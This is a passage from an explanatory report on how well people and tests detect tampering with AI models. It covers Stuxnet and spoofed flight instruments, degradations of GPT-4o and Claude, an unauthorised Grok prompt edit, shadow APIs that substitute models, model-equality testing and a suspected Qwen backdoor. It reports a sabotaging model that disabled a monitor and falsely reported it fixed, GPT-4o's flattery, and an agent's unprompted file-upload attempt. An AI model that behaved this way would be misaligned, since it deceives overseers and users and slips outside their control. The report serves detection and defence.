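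Smith and colleagues do not report how many pilots thought of an attack. Most handled the events as equipment faults, and some mentioned that faulty glide paths occur in practice. All the pilots had volunteered for a study of aviation cybersecurity, though they did not know which systems the researchers would attack or when. The researchers therefore regard the results as close to a best case. But the pilots flew alone with unfamiliar controls, and 26 of the 30 felt at least somewhat limited by this. A second pilot might have noticed problems sooner.

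Two other simulator studies, which Smith and colleagues summarise, falsified navigation more directly. In one, researchers created six kinds of attack on navigation and flight-management systems and inserted several into a single flight. Crews identified most of the attacks but missed some completely. In the other, attacks on ground-based navigation aids made pilots monitor their instruments less well, though a warning reduced this effect. So an attack that falsifies one instrument can also make pilots worse at monitoring the instruments that would contradict it.

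### Centrifuges that broke at Natanz

The best-known real case involved the staff of a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Attackers used malicious software called Stuxnet to damage the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium. Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, spent three years analysing the code for *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013).

Stuxnet contained two attacks. Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) explains that the more complex and stealthy one came first, and that a simpler one, which changed the speed of the centrifuges, followed years later. The first attack interfered with the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. While this attack ran, the plant's normal control program kept working but received false sensor readings. A passage of the analysis reproduced by Quotables (2018) describes these readings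 as "suggesting normal operation to human operators and any software-implemented alarm routines".

The plant's automatic alarms depended on the same falsified readings as the operators' screens, so adding more alarms of the same kind, or more people to watch the screens, would have made no difference.

The description comes from the code, which shows what the software would have displayed. How long it actually misled anyone has to be inferred. According to Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program*, someone submitted an early version to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but nobody understood what it was. Langner says the results of the first attack are unknown and that the attackers tried something different in 2009. The code therefore existed for more than two years before the damage that outside analysts could date, but this does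 not show that operators saw false readings for all or most of that time.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant* reports that one section of the plant had a major problem between November 2009 and late January 2010, which directly affected at least 11 cascades, or groups of linked centrifuges. The institute thinks operators may also have been quickly replacing broken machines in other cascades to keep them running.

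A broken centrifuge would have been hard for staff to miss, whatever their screens showed, but this model often broke even without sabotage, at rates of up to 10% a year according to officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Langner suspects that the attackers avoided destroying many machines at once because that would have alerted the operators. His guess fits the way the attack worked.

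Ordinary breakage can hide sabotage. In an invented example, a plant has 1,000 centrifuges and loses 100 a year, or about eight a month. Chance would make the monthly figure vary between roughly three and 14. An attacker who broke four more each month would raise the average to 12, which is within the normal range for a single month. The yearly total would rise from 100 to about 150, far too large an increase to be chance, but only someone who kept good records would notice. Even then, the plant's engineers might reasonably blame a bad batch of parts.

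The Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013) concludes that nobody would ever have discovered the first attack without the second, less careful one. This cannot be tested, because the second attack did happen. If it is right, operators' years of daily experience with the plant would not have been enough to expose a careful attacker.

### What exposed the falsified information

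An independent source of information helped most. The runway lights exposed the false glide path, and air traffic control helped expose the false aircraft, because the attacker controlled neither. By contrast, the screening AI in Mirsky and colleagues' experiment read the same altered scan as the radiologists, and the alarms at Natanz received the same false readings as the operators.

Someone supervising an AI model can apply the same test to each source of information they rely on. If a coding agent reports that all its tests passed, that report comes from the system under suspicion. The sabotaging model described earlier, which emptied a monitor's lists of warning signs, also reported that the monitor was fixed. A developer would learn more by running the tests on a separate machine that the agent cannot change, or by reading the operating system's own log of commands. The model's written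 reasoning falls between the two, because it often contains evidence that the final answer leaves out but is still produced by the model.

A second AI model can serve as an independent source if it comes from a different supplier and has access to the original material. If it is given only the first model's summary, it is in the same position as the screening AI. Two models trained on the same poisoned data might also share a fault. Unlike the runway lights, which are almost always right, a second model's output will often differ from the first's for harmless reasons.

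A warning was less reliable. It helped radiologists find added tumours and AI-generated X-rays but barely helped them notice removed tumours, and people who expected forgeries rejected many genuine images. A company that warned its staff about tampering in general could expect similarly mixed results. It would probably do better to name a specific sign, such as code that contacts an unfamiliar address, and tell staff how to check for it. It would also have to repeat the warning from time to time, since none of these experiments shows that people stay alert for months after one.

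An attacker who controls only the data cannot falsify a physical check. A biopsy could show that a tumour on a scan does not exist, and an engineer at Natanz could examine a broken rotor. The closest equivalent for an AI model is to check the real-world results of its work, such as whether a payment reached the right account. Such checks may come too late to prevent harm. They can also reveal damage without revealing that someone caused it, as happened at Natanz.

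Checking the file itself can reveal tampering that inspecting its effects would miss. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that scanners add a digital signature to each scan, so that any later change is detectable. The standard format for medical images already allows this, but they had not seen a hospital use it. A company that runs its own copy of an AI model can similarly compare the file with the developer's signed original. This would catch a change made after signing, however well the altered model behaved, but not poisoning during training, because the developer would have signed the poisoned model. Customers who can use a model only over the internet cannot check its file.

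People who operate an AI system can still rerun saved requests, as earlier sections described, and compare the old and new answers. The same kind of comparison helped the radiologists in Wang and colleagues' study, though it would seldom reveal a backdoor. Pilots make a similar check when they compare their height with the figure printed on the approach chart.

The pilots' other advantage was that they could act on a suspicion without proving it. They abandoned the landing, lost a few minutes and tried another method, and nobody expected them to determine first whether the cause was a fault or an attack. Similarly, a developer who thinks an assistant has changed could switch to another model for sensitive work while someone investigates. This is practical only if the company has an alternative ready and does not penalise staff for false alarms, since most suspicions will be wrong.

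## Deployed models that changed by accident, and how users noticed

When a company accidentally makes its own model worse, it tests whether anyone will notice. Three such incidents are well documented: an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, server faults that affected Anthropic's Claude in August and September 2025, and changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in March and April 2026. In all three, people noticed a problem that the company's tests had missed, but they had much more trouble working out what it was.

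### An update that felt slightly off

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial by itself but that together they weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

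Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users. It also ran what it calls "vibe checks", in which experienced model designers talk at length with a new version and judge whether it responds as the company intends. The company hopes that the testers' judgement, taste and knowledge of how the model is supposed to behave will help them catch problems the other tests miss.

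Some of these testers said that the new model "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the update. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Like the pilots with a suspicious glide path, OpenAI could have acted on the suspicion without proving it, though this would have delayed the release. It released the update instead, and later said this was "the wrong call".

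The user trial was a poor check on this fault. It measured users' ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used the model, and flattery could easily improve all three. OpenAI had also used the same kind of ratings to train the model, so the trial was not independent evidence.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The testers had partly noticed the problem before the release, but it took about three days of public use and monitoring by OpenAI to establish it.

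Accounts differ on how well the testers understood the problem. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests, though some testers were concerned about tone and style. A New York Times investigation, reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. But OpenAI describes testers who only sensed a change, whereas the employees' account implies that they also described it correctly and the company released the model anyway.

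Neither account shows how reliable vibe checks are in general, because neither gives a false alarm rate. Without one, a single correct warning is weak evidence of the testers' skill. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If testers had felt that most of them were slightly off, ignoring the same feeling in April would have been more reasonable than it looks in hindsight.

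The Star's reprint of the investigation (2025) reports that even earlier, in March, OpenAI's leaders received an influx of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. People who enjoy a model's behaviour have little reason to report it as a fault, so a company that waits for complaints may learn about some harmful changes late.

### Faults that affected some of Claude's answers

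The Claude incident of 2025 was harder to detect because most answers were normal. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that ran the models. The first began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer prompts. The second began on 25 August and corrupted the output of several models. The third was a compiler error that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

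The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code, according to *a postmortem of three recent issues*, a summary of Anthropic's own report. Even a new user would recognise a Thai word in an English email as a mistake. The compiler error was harder to notice. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, it made the system select lower-quality responses more often than it should have, so a user would need a good idea of the usual quality to notice the change.

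Users began to report worse answers in early August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company found these reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and began to investigate only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The routing fault had also spread by then. According to notes on the postmortem, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted at first. A load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

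Suppose that 5% of answers were normally wrong and, as a worst case, that every misrouted request produced a wrong answer. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the formula for comparing error rates implies that an observer would need to judge nearly 14,000 answers from before the change and as many from after it to detect it reliably. With 16% misrouted, about 70 from each period would be enough. Some people who complained in early August may therefore have been reacting to ordinary bad answers and been right about the change only by luck.

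The misrouted requests were also unevenly spread, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. One user might have had a whole afternoon of poor answers while a colleague had none. A run of bad answers is easier to notice than the same number scattered over a month, but the affected user would have had trouble convincing the colleague. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), an essay on both Claude incidents, puts the share of Claude Code users affected in 2025 at roughly 30%.

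Anthropic confirmed the faults in stages. By 30 August it had disclosed that Claude Opus 4.1 was degraded for 56.5 hours between 25 and 28 August, as Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted at the time. According to its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic described the routing fault on 9 September, five weeks after it began. The company had identified all the root causes by 12 September and published the full explanation on 17 September.

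Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from its own mistakes, according to *The Claude Code Nerf*. A model that makes an error during a test task and then corrects it still passes. A user in a long session sees each error and has to wait for each correction. The pass rate can therefore stay level while the work becomes slower and more frustrating, and a user who knows the model well may be better able to detect the change than a standard test.

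Users were right that quality had fallen, but the symptoms differed between models and platforms, which produced what Anthropic called "a confusing mix of reports". Nobody outside the company could have traced a few bad answers to a compiler error. Even so, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it identify and isolate the bugs, and promised better tools for investigating such reports without sacrificing privacy. It also denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load.

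### Seven weeks of complaints about Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes to Claude Code, the software around the models. None of the changes altered the models.

| Change | In effect | What users experienced | Why Anthropic's checks did not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent answers | Tests showed only a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for speed |
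| Bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | The tests before release were too narrow |

Anthropic made the first change on purpose and announced it in a message inside the product. Only the extent of the harm was accidental. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and the company began investigating in early March. As in 2025, it struggled to tell the complaints from normal variation. At first, neither its tests nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems. Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change.

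Anthropic's staff use Claude Code heavily, but many were poorly placed to notice the change in the public version because they were using a different version for testing new features. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

The bug was difficult to find even for people with full access. It had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and internal use. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one suppressed it in most command-line sessions, including when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

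Outside testers had trouble too. Marginlab's daily benchmark of Claude Code still showed normal results around the time complaints peaked in early April, according to *The Claude Code Nerf*. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* explains that with 50 tasks a day, the daily score has to move by almost 14 percentage points to count as a significant change. The threshold falls to about 5 points with a week of results and 2.3 with four weeks.

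Anthropic eventually measured the effect of the third change by removing lines from the model's instructions one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The daily benchmark would have run only about 200 tasks in the four days the change lasted, far too few to detect a drop of that size. It would probably have missed the bug as well, since automated tests don't normally leave a session idle for an hour.

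Experienced users described some of the symptoms well. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, the Microsoft researcher who later demonstrated a backdoored coding agent. He had set the reasoning effort to maximum, but for two weeks had found Claude Code "extremely sloppy", ignoring instructions and repeating mistakes. The lower default effort could not explain this, because he had overridden it. The reasoning bug, which was active at about that time, would be expected to cause repeated mistakes.

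Other users doubted themselves. In Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (2026), Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at Sully.ai, complained that people who raised concerns were made to question the quality of their own work. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Kris Kang, a product head at the software company JetBrains, said that when companies do not communicate changes, developers have to guess whether the problem is "their code, their prompt, the model, or the toolchain".

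Many users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately weakening the model because it was short of computing power. The company denied this, though it acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure. The users were partly right, because the first change did reduce how much computation Claude Code used by default. Anthropic said it made this change because of long delays and complaints from users that they were reaching their limits too quickly. But rationing does not explain a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning.

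Some estimates of the damage were much larger than anything Anthropic found. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. The 3% figure covers only one of the three changes and comes from a different kind of test, so the two do not directly contradict each other. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks. That rate is poor, but it is hardly evidence of a decline, because two older Claude models had rates of 50% and 51%.

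### An experienced user who measured the change

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, posted the most detailed complaint. Claude Code stores records of each session on the user's computer, so an experienced user can check an impression against months of past work. Ben Vanik used Claude to help analyse the records of several large programming projects. His report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 actions by the model, such as reading or editing a file.

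| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6% | 24% | 34% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 actions | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The records show that Claude was editing files without first reading them and roughly when this started, but not why. A developer who only felt that Claude had become careless could not have described the change this precisely.

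Vanik also tried to measure how much the model was thinking. Claude Code began hiding the text of the model's reasoning in early March, but each piece of reasoning still carried a coded signature. In 7,146 cases where both the text and the signature were available, their lengths were closely correlated (0.97). From the signatures, Vanik estimated that the typical piece of reasoning had shrunk by about two thirds by late February.

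Anthropic's explanations supported some of the analysis and contradicted other parts.

| Claim in the analysis | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|
| Claude Code had become worse at complex work | Confirmed |
| The model was reasoning less | Partly confirmed, through the lower default effort |
| The decline began in February | Not confirmed, since the earliest change it lists dates from 4 March |
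| The decline was linked to the hiding of the model's reasoning | Rejected, because hiding the text changed only the display |
| Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy | Not supported, since it found no fault in the systems that run the models |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that the symptoms in the analysis "align closely" with the three causes, but adds that Anthropic's explanation does not verify every claim. The match looks weaker than that. According to *The Claude Code Nerf*, Laurenzo's team had already set the reasoning effort to maximum, so the lower default should not have affected them. The records end on 1 April, before the instruction to write shorter messages. That leaves the reasoning bug, which could have affected only the last week of the data. Most of the measured decline had happened by then,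 and files read per edit had already fallen by more than half before 4 March.

Anthropic may have overlooked a cause, "adaptive thinking", which it introduced on 9 February to let the model decide how long to reason at each step. That date fits Vanik's data better than the date of any of the three confirmed changes. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an engineer's review of the case, reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, found in another user's sessions that the model had done no reasoning before some of its false statements. But Anthropic's final explanation does not mention adaptive thinking, and the review concludes that accurate measurements had led people, including its own author, to overconfident theories about the cause.

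The team's work had also changed. In February it ran one to three sessions at a time, but in early March it expanded to five to ten or more, across ten projects. New projects may need a different balance of reading and editing, and someone who supervises ten sessions may interrupt more often. The baseline also had little data. Claude had deleted most of the January records, and the published percentages imply that the first period had only about 1,200 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the next two.

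Several of the most striking figures are weaker than they look:

- The analysis reports an 80-fold rise in requests to the model between February and March. Yet it counts 5,608 prompts from the user in February and only 1,498 requests. A prompt normally causes at least one request, so the February records are probably incomplete.
- A program that caught the model trying to stop work early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But Vanik seems to have written it in response to the problem, so the earlier zero may mean only that it did not yet exist.
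- The claim about rationing relies on an 8.8-fold difference in reasoning between the best and worst hours of the day. The best hour had only 13 samples. Without the two hours that had 50 samples or fewer, the difference is about 2.6-fold, the same as before the decline.

Despite these problems, the complaint was right that Claude Code had become worse for many people, and Laurenzo's records made that much harder to dismiss. But even with experience and detailed records, Laurenzo dated the decline earlier than Anthropic did and blamed at least one change that Anthropic says was harmless.

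Another user's measurement gave a clearer result because the records contained the relevant fact. Sean Swanson examined 119,866 requests to find out why people were reaching their usage limits so quickly. From 1 February to 5 March, Claude Code stored all prompts for an hour so that it could reuse them cheaply. From 6 March it went back to storing many of them for only five minutes. An Anthropic engineer confirmed that the change was intentional. Swanson was right about what had changed and when, although Anthropic later blamed the reasoning bug for at least some of the complaints about limits.

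### What these incidents can show about tampering

Large groups of users can detect a broad shift within days or weeks, sometimes before the company's own tests do. They seem to notice faster when more answers are affected. Flattery throughout GPT-4o's conversations was clear to OpenAI within three days, while reports of a fault in 0.8% of requests were hard to tell apart from ordinary complaints for weeks. This fits the earlier calculations and suggests that users would probably soon notice a tampered model with a warmer tone or a general loss of skill.

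It is less clear how much familiarity helped. Long-term users led the complaints about Claude Code, and only people with old records could check the new behaviour against the old. But nobody compared long-term users with newcomers, who might also have noticed that the assistant kept forgetting its decisions. Heavy users also see more answers and are more likely to post about them.

Users also have to be watching the model to notice a change. One Claude Code user, quoted by InfoQ, pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious to someone working with the model directly but can go unnoticed for several tasks in an automated process. As companies give agents longer tasks with less supervision, crowds of users may become slower to detect even broad changes.

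The known incidents probably overstate how well users notice accidental changes. If companies accidentally made their models worse 100 times, and only the 20 cases that users noticed were documented, the record would suggest that users always notice. *The Claude Code Nerf* counts five waves of complaints about Claude in eight months and attributes every one to a real bug, but a list that starts with complaints cannot include bugs nobody complained about. It may also leave out complaints that had no real cause, and Willison wrote in 2025 that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded.

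The instruction to write shorter messages suggests that some small changes go unnoticed. It had passed weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found the 3% drop through wider tests it ran while investigating earlier complaints. If the instruction had been the only change that spring, the company might never have run those tests. A single developer would have had little chance of detecting the drop, according to the earlier calculations.

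None of these incidents involved an adversary trying to stay hidden. The faults put foreign characters into answers, made the model forgetful, or changed its manner with almost everyone. A competent attacker would avoid all of these effects, and a backdoor with a rare trigger would not have caused widespread complaints.

Even when users are right that something has changed, tampering would be hard to identify from their reports. Many Claude users suspected a deliberate act when the cause was mostly a series of mistakes, and real sabotage could easily produce the same complaints about sloppy work. In each incident, the company found the cause by reviewing records of its own changes. If an attacker had altered the model without leaving a trace in those records, investigators could have found an accidental bug from the same month, fixed it and stopped looking.

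## Deliberate and undisclosed changes, and false alarms

The models in the previous section got worse by accident. In May 2025, someone deliberately changed the instructions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, against the company's rules. Grok answers questions in public on the social network X, and users there noticed the same day.

### An unauthorised edit to Grok

According to xAI's statement, quoted by Gizmodo, the edit took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of Grok's reply to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

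The edit was easy to notice because it affected conversations about unrelated subjects. In the earlier formula, p was high because users did not have to mention anything in particular to trigger it, and q was high because nobody expects a remark about South Africa in an answer about baseball. Users needed no experience with Grok to notice it. The answers were also public, so people could see that others were getting the same remarks.

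Users in Velez and colleagues' experiment barely noticed the hidden instruction in eight weeks, because it brought up its subject only when it was relevant. If the edit to Grok had applied only to questions about South African politics, many readers would probably have taken the answers for the model's usual opinion.

Users could describe the change precisely, but they could not tell who had made it or why. Grok's answers conflicted. One user received a reply that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic (SpaceDaily), but its reply to CNBC was that nobody had programmed it to discuss the subject (eWeek). xAI published its explanation on Thursday night. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company admitted the edit had bypassed its review process for such changes. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white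 genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Outsiders cannot check xAI's account.

Grok also questioned the death toll of the Holocaust that month, and The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI did not clarify whether the same edit was responsible. In July, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) links that outburst to changes in Grok's instructions, one of which xAI then removed. Users saw offensive political remarks in both May and July, but xAI blamed a breach of its rules only for those in May. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions, so outsiders can look for changes that might explain its behavior, if the published text is what Grok actually runs on.

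### Models other than the one selected

Companies also switch models deliberately. In September 2025, ChatGPT users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some replies in emotional conversations seemed to come from a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained on X that OpenAI was testing a safety system that could send individual messages on sensitive topics to a reasoning model or to GPT-5. He said ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked.

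Earlier that month, OpenAI had announced its plan to route such conversations, but many users learned of it only after they had sensed the change. Many of them preferred GPT-4o for its manner, so they probably knew its style well. The case shows that some users who know a model well can detect a switch in the middle of a conversation. It doesn't show what share of them noticed, or how many people suspected a switch when there had been none.

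A reseller has a stronger reason to conceal a switch, because it can charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs. These services use their own accounts to sell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer does not offer them, and do not disclose where they send customers' requests.

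Many researchers had relied on shadow APIs. Zhang and colleagues began with 2,113 papers with published code from two major conferences. Of the 92 projects that used commercial models, 21 used a shadow API. The team then searched other published code for the same web addresses and eventually found 17 such services in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

The study does not establish how many of those papers used the wrong model. The team tested only three of the services, some time after most of the papers appeared, and does not report asking researchers whether they suspected anything. But few researchers would knowingly publish results under the wrong model's name, so any who received a substitute presumably did not notice.

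The team tested eight models at each of the three services, 24 in all. They used a fingerprinting program that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. In 11 cases (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model.

| Advertised model | Closest match | Services affected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
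| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek V3-0324 | 1 |

GLM-4-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B are small open models that are cheap to run, which fits a motive of saving money. But in four of the 11 cases, the match was a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered. A reseller trying to cut costs would have little reason to make that switch, so these cases may reflect careless routing or errors by the fingerprinting program. Errors alone cannot explain the whole result, because the program wrongly flagged only about 3% of genuine models in a controlled trial. At that rate, fewer than one false result would be expected among 24.

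How noticeable a substitute is depends on the task. Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% on a test of advanced science questions, close to the 44.6% of GPT-4o-mini, the model it apparently replaced. By the earlier formula for comparing error rates, a customer would need nearly 14,000 answers from each model to detect that difference reliably. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%, so about 100 answers from each would be enough. Someone who used the service for science questions could have worked with the substitute for years without noticing the drop in accuracy.

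A model can also pass the identity test and still perform badly. All three services appeared to supply the genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through them, compared with 84% through Google. Each service matched Google's answers on 49.57% to 49.65% of questions. Such similar rates suggest a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or setting, but Zhang and colleagues say the cause cannot be identified from performance alone. A researcher who had only these services' results might have concluded that Gemini was poor at medicine.

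### Comparing sampled answers with a reference

A statistical test can detect whether a model has changed, which these researchers could not do by eye. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two collections of answers, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the suspected service. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a single different answer doesn't show that the model has changed. The test therefore checks whether the two collections differ more than two collections from the same model would.

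In outline, the test works like this:

1. The tester chooses some prompts and collects several answers to each from the trusted copy.
2. The tester sends the same prompts to the service, with the same settings, and collects as many answers again.
3. A program measures how similar the answers to each prompt are, for example by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character. It calculates the average similarity between pairs of trusted answers (A), between pairs of answers from the service (B), and between mixed pairs (C).
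4. The program calculates A + B − 2C, which should be close to zero if both collections come from the same model.
5. The program shuffles the answers between the two collections many times and repeats the calculation, to see how large the result can get by chance.

If A is 0.42, B is 0.40 and C is 0.35, the result is 0.12. If only eight of 1,000 random shuffles produce a result that large, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the tester concludes that the service's answers differ from the reference.

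Gao and colleagues found that with an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median chance of 77% of detecting an altered model. In the summer of 2024, they used it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's open Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's original. A compressed copy of the model or a fault in the software that runs it could also cause such differences, so these companies were not necessarily cheating.

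Zhang and colleagues applied the same test to the three resellers and found a significant difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. If the resellers had been serving the official models unchanged, a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced about three significant differences. The result also depended on the prompts. The test found no significant difference between one reseller's GPT-5 and OpenAI's on competition mathematics, but it did find one on science questions.

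The team set up six services of their own, three genuine and three with a substitute, to find out how often these methods are wrong.

| Method | What it can establish | Genuine services wrongly flagged | Substitutes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting | Which known model is the closest match | 3% | 5% |
| Model Equality Testing | Whether the answers differ from the reference | 4.7% | 18.7% |

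These rates are far better than anything the earlier experiments found for people with no warning, and they do not depend on attention or long experience. But they may be optimistic, because the team modelled the three substitutions on patterns they had already found at the resellers. A test also cannot rule out a change the following week. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished the paper, and a service that remains open can change its supplier at any time.

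A comparison of this kind would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. Running each of 25 prompts ten times produces 250 answers but only 25 chances of including the trigger. If one prompt in 100,000 contained it, the chance of including it at least once would be 0.025%. Even 600 different prompts would raise this only to about 0.6%. Retraining a model to add a backdoor might slightly shift its ordinary answers, and a large enough test could detect that shift without the trigger, but it would show only that the model had changed.

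If an attacker poisoned the model before its developer released it, the trusted copy would also contain the backdoor, and comparing it with the operator's copy would reveal nothing wrong. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, avoids this problem by searching the model for traces of its poisoned training data. In one experiment, the researchers prompted 12 backdoored models in 510 ways each and analysed the outputs for leaked training examples. An operator worried about a reseller needs to compare copies, while one worried about the original developer needs a search for poisoned training data.

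### A suspected backdoor in Qwen

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes an incident in October 2026 that looked very much like the work of a backdoor. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, tried to send a file to a storage address in Beijing just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8 to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, a routine task from a Microsoft benchmark. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the computer had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to Alibaba's cloud service, but the attempt failed because Cohere's test environment had no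 outside connection.

Someone who used the model only for ordinary work would rarely see this. Cohere found such behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when it reran the same prompt, the model wrote a normal detection rule. There could still be up to 100 such attempts a week on a service that handled ten million agent steps in that time. The attempt was easy to recognise in the log, but a user who saw only the final answer might not have known about it.

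Cohere then tried to find what had triggered the behaviour. It gave the model the beginning of the model's own network command and had it complete the command hundreds of times. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share using an address on Cohere's list of suspicious hosts rose from 0.5% to 23%. Critics objected that this steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurred naturally, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). The original attempt had happened without such steering.

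In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point investigated a possible backdoor by replaying the recorded command 64 times. Each replay stopped the command just before the destination and let the model complete it, as Wes (2026) explains in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*. The model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. An attacker who wanted to collect stolen files would normally need the model to send them reliably to one place, but no single address can have appeared more than 13 times.

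In a second experiment, Check Point changed the order in which an earlier command listed two common transfer programs, curl and wget. This affected how often the model then wrote a network command with curl. Sensitivity to such a trivial detail fits model error better than a carefully planted instruction, though poorly made backdoors can also be triggered by details their makers did not intend.

Both experiments started after the model had begun to use a tool, as Check Point acknowledges. They show what it might do next, but not how often it would begin to use a tool or why it did so the first time. They also do not rule out a backdoor that starts an upload without fixing the destination, although such a backdoor would be of little use to its maker.

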